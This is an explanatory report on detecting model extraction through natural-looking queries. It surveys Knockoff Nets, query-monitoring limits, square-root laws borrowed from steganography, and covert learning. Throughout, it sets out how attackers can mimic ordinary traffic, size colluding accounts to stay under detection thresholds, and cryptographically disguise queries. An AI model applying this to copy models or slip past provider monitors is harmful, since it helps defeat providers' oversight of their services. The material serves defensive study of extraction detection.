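# Can model extraction through natural, benign-looking queries be detected?

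## How a model is copied with ordinary queries, and what detecting it means

Model extraction means using only a customer's access to a machine-learning model to copy what it can do. The copier sends the model inputs, keeps the answers, and trains another model to answer the same way. The target is usually a model that a company runs on its own servers and sells access to through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive replies. The company can keep the model's parameters and training data private, but it has to give customers the answers, and each answer leaks some information about the model (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, 2019).

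Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation becomes extraction when the provider of the original model has not permitted it. The same announcement accuses three other AI laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

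Research on extraction goes back to 2016. That year, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of API queries. Some later attacks on larger networks used a second network to generate the inputs. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), these attacks need millions of queries, while an attack that uses publicly available photographs needs thousands. A natural query is an input that nobody synthesised to probe the model, such as a real photograph or a real user's prompt. Using natural queries can therefore reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, as well as make the attack less conspicuous.

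### Knockoff Nets

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes an attack meant to copy image classifiers using public photographs. The attacker did not know a classifier's architecture, its training photographs or even what its output classes stood for, and could only submit a photograph and read the probability that the classifier gave to each class.

The attacker chooses a large pool of photographs, submits some of them to the original model, up to a fixed budget, and stores each one with the probabilities the model returns. The attacker then trains the student on these pairs to minimize the cross-entropy −Σ p_k log q_k, where p_k is the original's probability for class k and q_k is the student's. For a given photograph, this sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

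Orekondy and colleagues tried this on four classifiers: one for general objects, one for 200 bird species, one for indoor scenes, and one that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their main pool was ILSVRC, a research collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. Any overlap with the classifiers' own categories was coincidental. The simplest version of the attack picked photographs from the pool at random. The table gives the accuracy of each original and its student on the original's test photographs, after 60,000 queries.

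| Original's task | Classes also in the pool | Original | Student, random choice | Student, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96 of original) | 76.2% (0.97) |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89) | 69.7% (0.91) |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82) | 44.6% (0.77) |

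Surprisingly, the bird classifier's student recovered 89% of the original's accuracy even though its training photographs showed fewer than one in ten of the species. Many of the training pairs looked like nonsense, because a bird classifier must divide its probabilities among birds whatever the photograph shows. But the way it divides them still reveals how it sorts images. Switching to 550,000 photographs from another collection, OpenImages, made little difference, changing the student's share of the original's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

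However, both originals and students started from networks already trained on ImageNet, the collection to which ILSVRC belongs, so the student only had to learn how to map features it already had onto the original's classes. Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs against five classifiers, and their students reached 75 to 97% of the originals' accuracy. They also found that the copy was worse when the student's architecture differed from the original's, when the queries were less varied, and when the service returned only the top class. The two groups differ somewhat on architecture, since Orekondy and colleagues found that two common families of network could copy each other about equally well. Both found that coarser answers made the copy less accurate. The student of the object classifier kept 76 to 84% of its accuracy with only the top class, and 96%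 with the top five probabilities.

The adaptive version of the attack uses the original's replies to choose photographs, instead of choosing them at random. Every photograph in the pool has a label ("goldfinch", "ladder"), which need not correspond to anything in the original's output. The algorithm picks a label, submits photographs that carry it, and scores the result. The score rises when the original is confident, when the replies spread over many classes, and when the student's predictions still differ from the original's. Labels that score above the recent average become more likely to be picked again. Against the bird classifier, the algorithm increasingly chose pictures of birds and other animals, although it had no information about what the classifier was for.

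How many queries this saves depends on the pool. When Orekondy and colleagues included the original's own training photographs in a larger pool of 2.2 million, the bird student needed only 10,000 adaptively chosen queries to match the accuracy it reached with 60,000 random ones. With unrelated photographs, the gains were marginal. They describe the improvement in accuracy as consistent across all the classifiers, but in their results the eye-disease student did worse with adaptive choice from ILSVRC. They attribute that classifier's poor result to its confidence about every image it received, which left the algorithm little to learn from.

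They also copied a commercial service that describes faces. With about $30 in queries, the student reached 76 to 82% of the service's performance. For this service, they had to send photographs of faces, because it returned nothing useful for other pictures. The attack remains standard in research. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it as one of two extraction methods throughout its experiments.

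### The same attack on a language model

Copying a chat model takes the same three steps, with prompts in place of photographs and written replies in place of probabilities. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, assembled campaigns from public datasets and from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The datasets contained machine-generated maths problems (MetaMathQA), coding problems (Magicoder) and general instructions (Alpaca), as well as school maths problems written by people (GSM8K).

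To see what an attacker would gain, Khilar trained a small student model of 360 million parameters on the resulting prompt-answer pairs. The student solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems before training. It gained 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 MetaMathQA pairs, 10.4 with 3,000, and 15.9 with 10,000, so ten times the queries roughly doubled the gain. The answers came from the dataset rather than a live model under attack, and the student was tiny by current standards. The results therefore illustrate how ability grows with the number of queries, but they can't be used to estimate what a well-funded laboratory could take from a frontier model.

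A picture of a lorry is out of place at a bird classifier, whoever sends it. A general text assistant has no such narrow task, so a maths problem is a normal thing to ask it, but the proportion of maths problems from one account may still be abnormal. In Khilar's WildChat data, only 1.48% of ordinary queries fell in the region useful for a maths campaign, so an account that asks about little else is unusual.

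### Three meanings of "natural"

People who disagree about detection are often talking about different attackers. "Natural" can mean three things, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

Natural queries can be real inputs that are unrelated to the service's task. Most of the Knockoff Nets experiments used such inputs, for example sending holiday photographs and pictures of household objects to a classifier of retinal images. A provider can look for this mismatch, and Atli and colleagues built a filter that does so.

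It can also mean real inputs typical of the service's users, such as bird photographs sent to the bird classifier or everyday chat messages sent to a chat model. Atli and colleagues concede that neither their own filter nor any other detection technique of the time applies when the attacker has photographs from the same distribution as the original's training data. The copy can also improve, because it is now trained on the same kind of data as the original. Their concession covers methods that inspect inputs one by one or by type. The attacker still chooses how many inputs to send, in what proportions and order, and from which accounts, and any of these choices may differ from what customers do.

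Finally, it can mean requests from real users. The attacker runs a relay, which forwards customers' requests to the model and can keep the answers for training. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of one relay that passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. The customers choose the questions, the timing and the follow-ups. A relay may still leave traces if it mixes several customers' requests in one account or forwards only the valuable ones.

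One of Khilar's experiments suggests that the difference between typical inputs and relayed requests is measurable. Khilar filled the attacker's accounts with real WildChat prompts taken at random from a pool, so each account combined genuine prompts into a history that no real user had produced. The study's most robust detector never caught these accounts at its working threshold, but it scored traffic containing them higher than clean traffic in about 88% of comparisons. Khilar suspects that pooling different people's prompts raised the scores.

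### Detection as a test between two query laws

All this becomes more exact with the idea of a query law: the probability distribution that generates the queries of a user or a group, including the way the queries depend on one another. Write P₀ for the law of ordinary traffic and P₁ for the law of traffic that includes extraction. A detector is a rule that takes in a batch of queries and either fires or stays quiet. Two numbers describe it:

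- the false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that it fires when the batch comes from P₀;
- the power is the probability that it fires when the batch comes from P₁.

Power has to be judged together with the false-alarm rate α, because a detector that always fires has perfect power but is useless. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) follows the normal procedure, which is to fix a tolerable α and look for the rule with the greatest power. It also allows for the attacker's queries being mixed with everyone else's. If a fraction ρ of the traffic comes from the attacker, with distribution P_a, the provider has to distinguish P₀ from the mixture (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρP_a.

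Mixing an attacker's queries with ordinary ones dilutes the signal. Suppose a rule flags 1% of ordinary queries and 50% of the attacker's, and the attacker sends one query in a hundred. The share of flagged queries rises from 1% to 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or 1.49%. In a batch of 10,000 queries, the provider would see about 149 flags instead of the expected 100. If queries were independent, the count would ordinarily differ from 100 by only about 10, so 149 would be easy to notice.

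But queries are not independent. Innocent users tend to send similar queries at the same time, which is called benign coordination. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. Benign coordination makes ordinary counts vary far more than the textbook calculation allows. Habits also change over time. Khilar used early weeks of WildChat to set fixed alarm thresholds that would fire in 1% of clean weeks, but they fired in 12% of the clean weeks that followed. A false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the provider's knowledge of P₀, which goes out of date as habits change.

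A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because one false alarm per hundred queries, per hundred accounts or per hundred weeks creates very different amounts of work. A rate that is unworkable for a detector that judges each account separately can be acceptable for one that judges a whole week's traffic at once.

### Why a 1% error rate is too high

When colluding accounts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are colluding, meaning that they look separate but serve a single extraction campaign. Khilar uses these figures to illustrate the share of colluders at production scale, 0.05%. Suppose also that a detector examines each account, catches all 50 colluders, and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per account. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,950 innocent accounts, so fewer than 5% of its roughly 1,050 flags would be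 correct.

In general, if a share π of accounts collude, the proportion of correct flags is

π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

With π this small, the result depends almost entirely on α. The example already assumes perfect power, so it can't be improved there. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one innocent account in 2,000.

A flag of this quality does not justify closing an account, but it is still useful because it raises the chance that a given account is guilty from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 21. A second check with a 1% false-alarm rate would leave about 10 innocent accounts alongside the 50 guilty ones, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the first. That condition is hard to meet, because a company that sends a model thousands of test questions to decide whether to buy it will probably trigger both checks for the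 same reason.

The example also shows why laboratory results may not carry over to real services. In the main experiments of Khilar, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts examined, hundreds of times their share in the example.

There are four views on whether a provider can detect extraction through natural queries. One is that no provider can, because no test can distinguish an attacker's queries from ordinary users' if both have the same distribution. A second is that the queries do reveal extraction, since training a student model takes a mix of inputs that ordinary customers do not send. A third expects little from the content of the queries and relies instead on account data, such as how many queries an account sends and who pays for it. The fourth is that monitoring is not enough and the provider must intervene, either by changing its responses or by slowing down suspected accounts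 at random times to see whether their work turns up elsewhere.

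## The case that it cannot be detected: traffic with the same statistics as real users'

If query traffic has the same distribution with and without extraction, a detector that uses only the queries raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 1% of weeks without extraction would also flag 1% of weeks with extraction, which is no better than picking weeks at random.

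In this form, the argument applies only if the attacker's accounts leave the statistics of the whole service unchanged, which is a demanding condition. Khilar proves a version with a weaker condition, in which the attacker only has to behave like one group of customers who use the service some of the time.

### The law-matching bound

Suppose that a provider examines its traffic one week at a time, and that an innocent group of customers appears in some of those weeks. It might be a class working through a set of maths problems. Let π now stand for the fraction of weeks in which the group appears, rather than a share of accounts. Khilar makes two assumptions:

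- When the group appears, its queries have the same joint law as the campaign's. This covers the wording and order of the queries and any resemblance between one account and another.
- The group's queries are independent of the rest of the week's traffic.

Under these assumptions, no test with false-alarm rate α can have power above α/π. The proof takes four steps.

1. Consider only the clean weeks in which the group appears. Let f be the probability that the test fires in such a week.
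2. A week with a campaign contains ordinary traffic plus the campaign's queries, and a week with the innocent group contains ordinary traffic plus the group's queries. By the two assumptions, both kinds of week have the same distribution. The test therefore fires with probability f during a campaign too, so f is its power.
3. The group appears in a fraction π of clean weeks, so alarms in those weeks contribute π × f to the false-alarm rate.
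4. The whole false-alarm rate is at most α. So π × f ≤ α, which means f ≤ α/π.

If α = 1% and π = 20%, then out of 1,000 clean weeks, the provider tolerates about 10 false alarms, and the class appears in about 200. Even if all 10 alarms fall in weeks with the class, the test fires in only 10 of those 200 weeks, or 5%. A week with a campaign is statistically just like one of the 200, so the test's power is at most 5%.

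This limit cannot be lowered. If the provider could recognise such a group without error, it could raise the alarm at random on one in twenty of the group's appearances, and its test would have a power of exactly 5%.

The proof makes no assumption about how the test works. Unlike limits that rest on computational hardness, it applies even to a provider that has unlimited computing power and knows both query distributions exactly. A better detector can't help without a different kind of evidence. Khilar concludes that a lasting defence needs some feature whose distribution differs between campaigns and innocent groups.

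However, the bound matters only if lookalike groups are common compared with the false-alarm rate. With α = 1%, a lookalike group that appears in 5% of weeks still allows a power of up to 20%, and one that appears in 1% of weeks allows 100%, so the bound imposes no limit. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often innocent groups behave exactly like the campaign. Only providers have the logs that could show this.

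A longer campaign can be easier to detect. If the provider judges several weeks together, π becomes the probability that an innocent group behaves like the campaign for that whole period. Suppose the class appeared in 20% of weeks, independently from week to week. It would appear in all three weeks of a three-week period with probability 0.8%, so the bound would no longer restrict a three-week test with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Real classes last for a term, so the probability would fall more slowly. Still, an attacker who continues for months needs innocent groups that behave the same way for that long.

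### The same argument in steganography

Khilar traces the bound to steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a secret message. In the standard example, two prisoners can communicate only through a warden, who will punish them for anything that looks like a code. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined success for the prisoners in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). The warden receives either ordinary messages or messages with hidden content, and has to guess which. The warden's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of guessing "hidden" in the two cases, or, in this report's terms, the power minus the false-alarm rate. A scheme is secure if no warden with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

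In their method, the prisoners share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible message. To send a 1, the sender draws ordinary messages until one maps to 1, then sends it unaltered. The receiver uses the key to read the bit. The assignment looks random to anyone without the key, so choosing messages this way doesn't noticeably change their distribution.

The analogy with extraction is close but imperfect. The prisoner can use any ordinary message, because the key gives it a meaning that the warden cannot see. Someone copying a model's ability at maths needs answers to maths questions, which the provider can recognise. If the attacker's accounts match the distribution of the whole service's traffic, they can ask useful questions only as often as everyone else does, which is 1.48% of the time in Khilar's data. The simulated campaigns there used 50 colluding accounts that together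 sent about 1,640 queries a week, so accounts that perfectly imitated the average user would send about 24 useful queries a week between them.

An attacker who wants more can copy an innocent group that asks many useful questions, in which case the law-matching bound applies. Or they can depart slightly from ordinary traffic and hope that the provider does not notice.

### How evidence builds up when the match is imperfect

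Suppose P₀ and P₁ now stand for the probability distributions of a single query, that they differ slightly, and that a monitor knows both. For each query x from the accounts it watches, the monitor can compute the likelihood ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x), which measures how much more probable the query is under extraction than under ordinary use. If the queries are independent, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add up, so evidence accumulates over many queries even if each one provides almost none.

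Abraham Wald analysed the resulting test in the 1940s. The monitor adds up the logarithms and raises the alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α). For α = 1%, this is about 4.6, which means the queries so far are 100 times as probable under extraction as under ordinary use. Under ordinary use, this likelihood ratio has an average of 1 however many queries arrive. A quantity that is never negative and keeps an average of 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so false alarms stay rare.

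During a campaign, the total rises with each query by an average of

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(x) ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)).

This is the relative entropy of P₁ from P₀. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives the expected detection time:

number of queries ≈ ln(1/α) / D(P₁‖P₀).

The formula is approximate because it ignores how far the last query carries the total past the threshold. It also assumes that the monitor keeps running until it detects the campaign. Under Wald's fuller formula, a monitor that is allowed to miss one campaign in ten needs about 17% fewer queries. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's.

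Khilar applies this result to weekly scores and concludes that imitation delays detection but does not prevent it. An attacker who halves the relative entropy doubles the detection time. The provider can cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, and only double the detection time, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of that rate.

### The least detectable campaign

An attacker who has to depart from ordinary traffic will want to do so as inconspicuously as possible. Let S be the set of useful queries, p the share of ordinary queries that fall in S, and c the larger share that the attacker wants. Any query law Q with a share c of useful queries satisfies

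D(Q‖P₀) = d(c‖p) + c × D(Q_S‖P_S) + (1 − c) × D(Q_R‖P_R),

where

d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

Q_S and P_S are the distributions of the attacker's and ordinary users' queries within S, and Q_R and P_R are the same for all remaining queries. The term d(c‖p) is the unavoidable evidence from the attacker's proportion of useful queries. The other two terms measure how unusual the queries are in other ways, such as reading like textbook exercises instead of user messages. These two terms are never negative, and they are zero if the attacker's useful queries have the same distribution as real users' useful queries and the rest have the same distribution as real users' other queries.

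So the least detectable campaign consists of real users' queries in different proportions, and the attacker doesn't need to invent natural-looking ones. Khilar reaches the same conclusion using a theorem Imre Csiszár published in 1975, and adds that no feature computed from the queries can give the monitor more than d(c‖p) nats per query against such a campaign.

For maths in WildChat, p is 1.48%. Suppose half the attacker's queries are useful. Each useful query is 0.5/0.0148, or about 34, times as probable under the campaign as under ordinary use, which adds 3.52 to the running total. Each other query is 0.5/0.9852, or about 0.51, times as probable, which subtracts 0.68. The average gain is therefore (3.52 − 0.68)/2, or 1.42 nats per query. The monitor's threshold is 4.6 nats, so it detects the campaign in about four queries. The table repeats the calculation for smaller shares of useful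 queries.

| Useful share of the campaign's queries | Evidence per query (nats) | Queries until detection at α = 1% | Useful queries sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.42 | about 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 175 | 9 |
| 2% | 0.00084 | about 5,500 | 110 |

If 2% of the attacker's queries are useful, the campaign lasts more than three weeks at 1,640 queries a week. But ordinary users sending 5,500 queries would have asked about 82 useful questions, so the attacker has gained fewer than 30 extra.

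These numbers seem very favourable to the provider, but they describe a monitor that no provider has. It is given the distributions of the attacker's queries and of ordinary queries, and told which accounts to watch. It also models every ordinary user as asking about maths 1.48% of the time, independently from one query to the next. Against a campaign with a useful share of 50%, two maths questions in a row would trigger it, and a real student with homework would ask those within minutes. The calculation is a limit on how well any monitor could do against these campaigns, not a forecast of what a working one would achieve.

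### The square-root law

When c is close to p, the unavoidable evidence simplifies to

d(c‖p) ≈ (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

The important part is the square. An attacker who halves the excess share of useful queries gives away only a quarter as much evidence per query. Over n queries, the attacker sends m = n(c − p) useful queries beyond those that ordinary users would have sent, and the evidence adds up to m²/(2p(1 − p)n). Setting this equal to the threshold ln(1/α) and solving for m gives

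m = √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)).

The number of extra useful queries, m, therefore grows only with the square root of the total number sent, n. At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, n is 19,680. With p = 1.48% and α = 1%, m is about 51. Ordinary users would send about 291 useful queries in the same volume, so the attacker gets about 342. If the attacker sent four times as many queries, m would only double to about 103, while the number expected from ordinary users would quadruple to about 1,165.

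At 51 extra queries, the monitor has, on average, enough evidence to raise the alarm, so 51 is not a safe allowance. For a monitor that only counts useful queries over the twelve weeks, the expected count is 291, with a standard deviation of about 17. The 51 extra queries bring the count to 342, which is three standard deviations too high, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch it roughly three times in four. To keep the chance of being caught below 5%, the attacker would have to stop at about 11 extra queries.

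Khilar takes the law from two older fields. In steganography, it is credited to a 2007 paper by Andrew Ker. Ker's earlier paper, *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, found that the amount someone can safely hide in a collection of files grows only with the square root of the number of files. It also found that spreading the hidden material over all the files is often a mistake. Similarly, spreading an extraction campaign over every available account may not always be safest for an attacker.

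Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simple proof for a file of n independent bits, where hiding a message affects m of them and slightly changes how often they equal 1. Counting the ones eventually reveals the message with near certainty if m grows faster than √n, but if m grows more slowly, every possible detector eventually does little better than guessing. Ker also reports seeing this square-root pattern in how real detectors perform on images. If files with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent files, the hidden amount can instead grow in proportion to n.

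The law also applies to radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) studied a sender who hides a transmission in background noise while a warden listens. They proved that the sender can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel while keeping the warden's two error rates close to what guessing would give. A sender who tries to send more will eventually either alert the warden or fail to get the message through. This limit holds even if the warden knows nothing about the sender's code and only measures the total power received, much as counting useful queries is enough in the example above.

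Bash and colleagues explain that such different problems lead to the same law because, for small departures from the innocent distribution, relative entropy grows with the square of the departure. The extraction formula uses the same property.

### A monitor that does not know which accounts to watch

A provider normally does not know which accounts' queries to combine, and some of its customers ask about little except maths. An attacker can use both facts by making each colluding account pose as one of these maths customers. In Khilar's data, such customers make up a share q = 0.25% of accounts in a given week.

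Assume that the imitation is perfect, so that each colluding account sends what a real customer of this type would send. Looking at any one account then reveals nothing. The only thing left to notice is that there are too many accounts of this type. Among A accounts, the provider expects Aq of them, with a standard deviation of √(Aq(1 − q)). If K of the accounts are colluders, the expected number rises by K(1 − q), because a few of those accounts would have been of this type anyway. The weekly evidence is then about K²(1 − q)/(2Aq) nats. Over w weeks, it reaches the alarm threshold when

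K = √(2Aq × ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q))).

For 100,000 accounts over twelve weeks with α = 1%, K is about 14. The provider expects about 250 maths customers in a normal week, give or take 16, so 14 more would not stand out in any one week, but their presence in all twelve weeks adds up.

Fourteen accounts can collect far more than the 51 extra queries in the earlier calculation. Khilar's simulated accounts sent about 33 queries a week each. At that rate, 14 accounts would send about 5,500 queries in twelve weeks. If even half of them were useful, the attacker would have about 2,800. Most of this difference comes from treating innocent customers more realistically. Some of them ask about maths all the time, so an account that does so is no longer strong evidence of extraction.

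As before, an ideal monitor has enough evidence on average at 14 colluders, so an attacker who wants to be safe would have to use fewer. This limit grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so a service a hundred times as large could hide ten times as many colluders, though their share of all accounts would be a tenth as large. Khilar notes that the limit is low because maths customers are rare, not because the monitor is sophisticated. If maths customers made up 25% of accounts, the same formula would allow about 160 colluders.

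### If the queries are not independent

All these calculations assume some form of independence. Real traffic violates this assumption in several ways, some of which help the provider and others the attacker.

Innocent customers influence one another, which helps the attacker. In the last example, each account's type was an independent draw, so the weekly number of maths customers had a standard deviation of about 16. If homework deadlines and new courses tripled that, the formula would allow about 42 colluders instead of 14. The attacker also benefits if the same customers return every week. Twelve weekly counts then provide less evidence than twelve independent ones, because an unusually high count may just reflect who happened to sign up. In the extreme case, where an unknown but fixed set of customers sends the maths questions throughout, the extra weeks add no information and the limit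 stays at its one-week value of about 48.

A customer's queries depend on one another because people ask follow-up questions, return to old subjects and rephrase requests that failed. This mostly helps the provider detect extraction. If an attacker picks each prompt independently, the sequence can look unnatural even when every prompt in it looks natural.

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, studied this mistake for hidden messages. They took a scheme that is secure when the sender chooses each document based on everything sent before, and restricted the sender to considering only the last few documents. The restricted scheme stays secure only if ordinary documents effectively don't depend on anything earlier. They also constructed an artificial example in which considering one document too few lets a detector expose almost every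 attempt.

Ordinary chat is probably easier to imitate than an example built to make the sender fail, but the same error appears in Khilar's simulations, where accounts that combined different people's prompts scored as more suspicious than clean traffic. An attacker can reduce the problem by copying whole conversations, or a whole week of one person's use, but then has less freedom to choose useful queries.

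The square-root law can still hold when the elements of a file depend on one another. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended it to files in which each element depends on the one before. Ker conjectures that it holds more widely, as long as the influence of earlier elements fades exponentially. A similar change to Khilar's formula covers sessions in which each query depends on the one before. The numbers change, but the evidence the attacker gives away still grows with the square of the departure from real users' traffic.

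The law-matching bound requires a different kind of independence, between the innocent group and the rest of the week's traffic. This independence can fail in a way that helps the provider. For example, real maths classes appear during term, alongside essay questions and complaints about exams. A campaign that imitates a class perfectly in mid-August lacks that background traffic, and the provider can compare its week with other August weeks, when π may be close to zero.

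### If the provider does not know the ordinary law

The detection-time formula and the square-root law both assume that the monitor knows P₀ exactly. Real providers have to estimate it from past traffic, and any uncertainty helps the attacker. If the provider regards a family of query laws as possibly innocent, Khilar shows that the smallest relative entropy between P₁ and any member of that family replaces D(P₁‖P₀) in the detection-time formula. If P₁, the campaign's query law, belongs to the family, this minimum is zero and the expected detection time is infinite.

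A little uncertainty about normal traffic is enough to change the result. Suppose the ordinary share of maths queries drifts, and the provider knows only that it lies between 1.48% and 2%. An attacker can then add useful queries until the share reaches 2%, and the increase will look like an innocent change in users' habits. In 12 weeks this yields about 102 extra queries instead of 51. In 48 weeks it yields about 409 instead of 103, because the number of extra queries now grows in proportion to total traffic.

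Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, mention uncertainty about the noise as one of the situations in which the square-root law may not hold. However, Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, found a parallel to the law for detectors that know the innocent source imperfectly. More traffic will reduce a provider's uncertainty about its real users if the uncertainty comes from having too little data, but if it comes from customers changing their habits, even a large store of last year's traffic may not help.

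A provider that relies on history is also limited in how fast it can gather evidence. Without exact probability distributions, it can rank the current week against past periods, and the strongest possible result is that this week is more extreme than all of them. In one method that Khilar uses, with 320 past periods, a single week can contribute at most about 2.24 nats of evidence. The threshold for α = 1% is 4.6 nats, so even a blatant campaign takes three weeks to reach it.

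None of this weakens the law-matching bound, which already assumes a provider with perfect knowledge. A provider that knows less can only do worse.

### If the attacker does not know the ordinary law

An attacker needs to know how real users behave before imitating them. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove in the journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* that secure hiding requires the ability to sample from ordinary communication. In the original paper, they call this sampling the weakest point of their constructions. Their proofs assume that the sender can draw as many independent ordinary messages as needed, all continuing the same conversation, and they doubt that a person could do this.

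Attackers who copy models usually face a worse version of the problem, because they cannot see other customers' queries. They can use public logs, but these may come from a different service, a different kind of customer or an earlier year. Khilar's simulations gave the attacker an easier task, because its pool of natural prompts came from a random 20% of users in the same log that the monitor was protecting. Attackers who run relays have a similar advantage in practice, since real customers supply the queries.

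Small errors in imitation can make a campaign much easier to detect. In the earlier example, 2% of queries are useful and the ideal monitor needs about 5,500 queries to detect the campaign. If the useful queries also differ from real users' maths questions by one nat each, a typical one is about 2.7 times as probable under the attacker's distribution as under the ordinary one. Because they make up 2% of the traffic, they add only 0.02 nats per query. That is still more than twenty times the evidence from the proportion alone, and it cuts the detection time to about 220 queries.

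To use this evidence, the provider has to know more accurately than the attacker what real maths questions look like. Filler and colleagues argue that for complicated material such as digital images, neither side has perfect knowledge, so perfect hiding is unlikely ever to exist. The same is probably true of chat traffic that the attacker has to construct. The provider sees all its customers' queries, while an attacker without customers has to guess at them.

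## The cryptographic case against query monitors

The detection-time formula assumes that the monitor can compute how much more probable each query is under extraction than under ordinary use. Cryptography can make this computation infeasible. Two query distributions can differ greatly even though no program can tell them apart in a reasonable time, just as an encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key. An attacker who can arrange this can ask questions that ordinary customers never would without such a program detecting it. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows how to do this for some simple kinds of model.

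### Why an attacker would choose queries

Some functions are much easier to learn from chosen inputs than from random examples. *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Ozer and Yun, 2026), starts with a line that separates two classes of points on a circle. To locate the line with an error of at most ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones, because each answer can halve the remaining range. For an error of at most one part in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand random examples or ten chosen ones.

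The gap is far wider for a noisy parity function. A parity function has a secret string of bits, k, that marks some positions of the input. It returns 1 if an odd number of the marked positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. The noisy version sometimes returns the wrong bit. Finding k from random examples is called Learning Parity with Noise, or LPN. According to Ozer and Yun, the fastest known method takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for n-bit inputs, which is too many to run when n is large.

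The same problem is easy with chosen queries. The learner submits a random string, flips its first bit and submits it again. If the two answers differ, the first position is probably marked, and repeating the test with a few fresh strings makes the result reliable. Doing this for every position takes only slightly more than n queries.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats extraction as learning from chosen queries, and uses this approach to copy both linear and non-linear classifiers without any other data. But pairs of query strings that differ in one bit are easy to notice. Canetti and Karchmer add that anyone who saw the queries and answers of such a learning algorithm could also learn the function, for every earlier algorithm they knew of.

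### What covert learning guarantees

The motivating example comes from biology, not model theft. A biologist wants to find out which molecules bind to a protein, but anyone can watch the experiments in her lab. She needs to learn from her experiments without onlookers learning anything from them.

In the formal version, a learner queries a function while an observer sees all the queries and answers. Both have to be efficient, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The learner first picks a hypothesis class H, the set of models it will compare its result with, such as decision trees up to a certain size. A covert learning algorithm meets two conditions:

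- **Completeness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a model whose error is at most ε above that of the best model in H. The error is the probability of disagreeing with the function on a random input.
- **Privacy:** an efficient program, the simulator, can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient test can tell from the real one. The simulator receives only random examples of the function and the number of queries. It does not know H.

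The second condition means that the observer gains nothing beyond random examples. A fake record made from random examples alone would let the observer work out anything it could efficiently work out from the real one. The guarantee cannot be stronger, because the observer sees some answers whatever the learner does. It also does not hide the number of queries.

Unlike the biologist's onlookers, a model's provider already knows the function. This doesn't matter, because under the general definition the observer cannot tell the real record from the fake even if it chooses the function itself. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hiding the learner's strategy and hiding the function it is learning. Only the strategy is worth hiding from a provider.

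### How to disguise a query

Canetti and Karchmer's first construction learns noisy parities. Take inputs of six bits and suppose that k = 010010, so positions 2 and 5 are marked. The learner wants to know whether position 2 is marked. The plain way to ask is to submit 010000, whose only 1 is in that position. The covert way has five steps:

1. Submit six random strings and record the answers. Two of them are 101101, with answer 0, and 001110, with answer 1.
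2. Secretly pick these two and add them bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The sum is 100011.
3. Flip a few bits at random. Here the learner flips only the fourth, which gives 100111.
4. Add the plain query, 010000, and submit the result, 110111. Both marked positions hold a 1, so the answer is 0.
5. Add the answers for the two secretly picked strings, 0 and 1, to this answer. The total is 1, so position 2 is marked.

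The decoding works because the parity of a sum of strings is the sum of their parities. Once the learner removes the contributions of the two picked strings, only the answer to the plain query remains. The flip in step 3 did not change the result because position 4 is unmarked, but a flip in position 5 would have reversed it.

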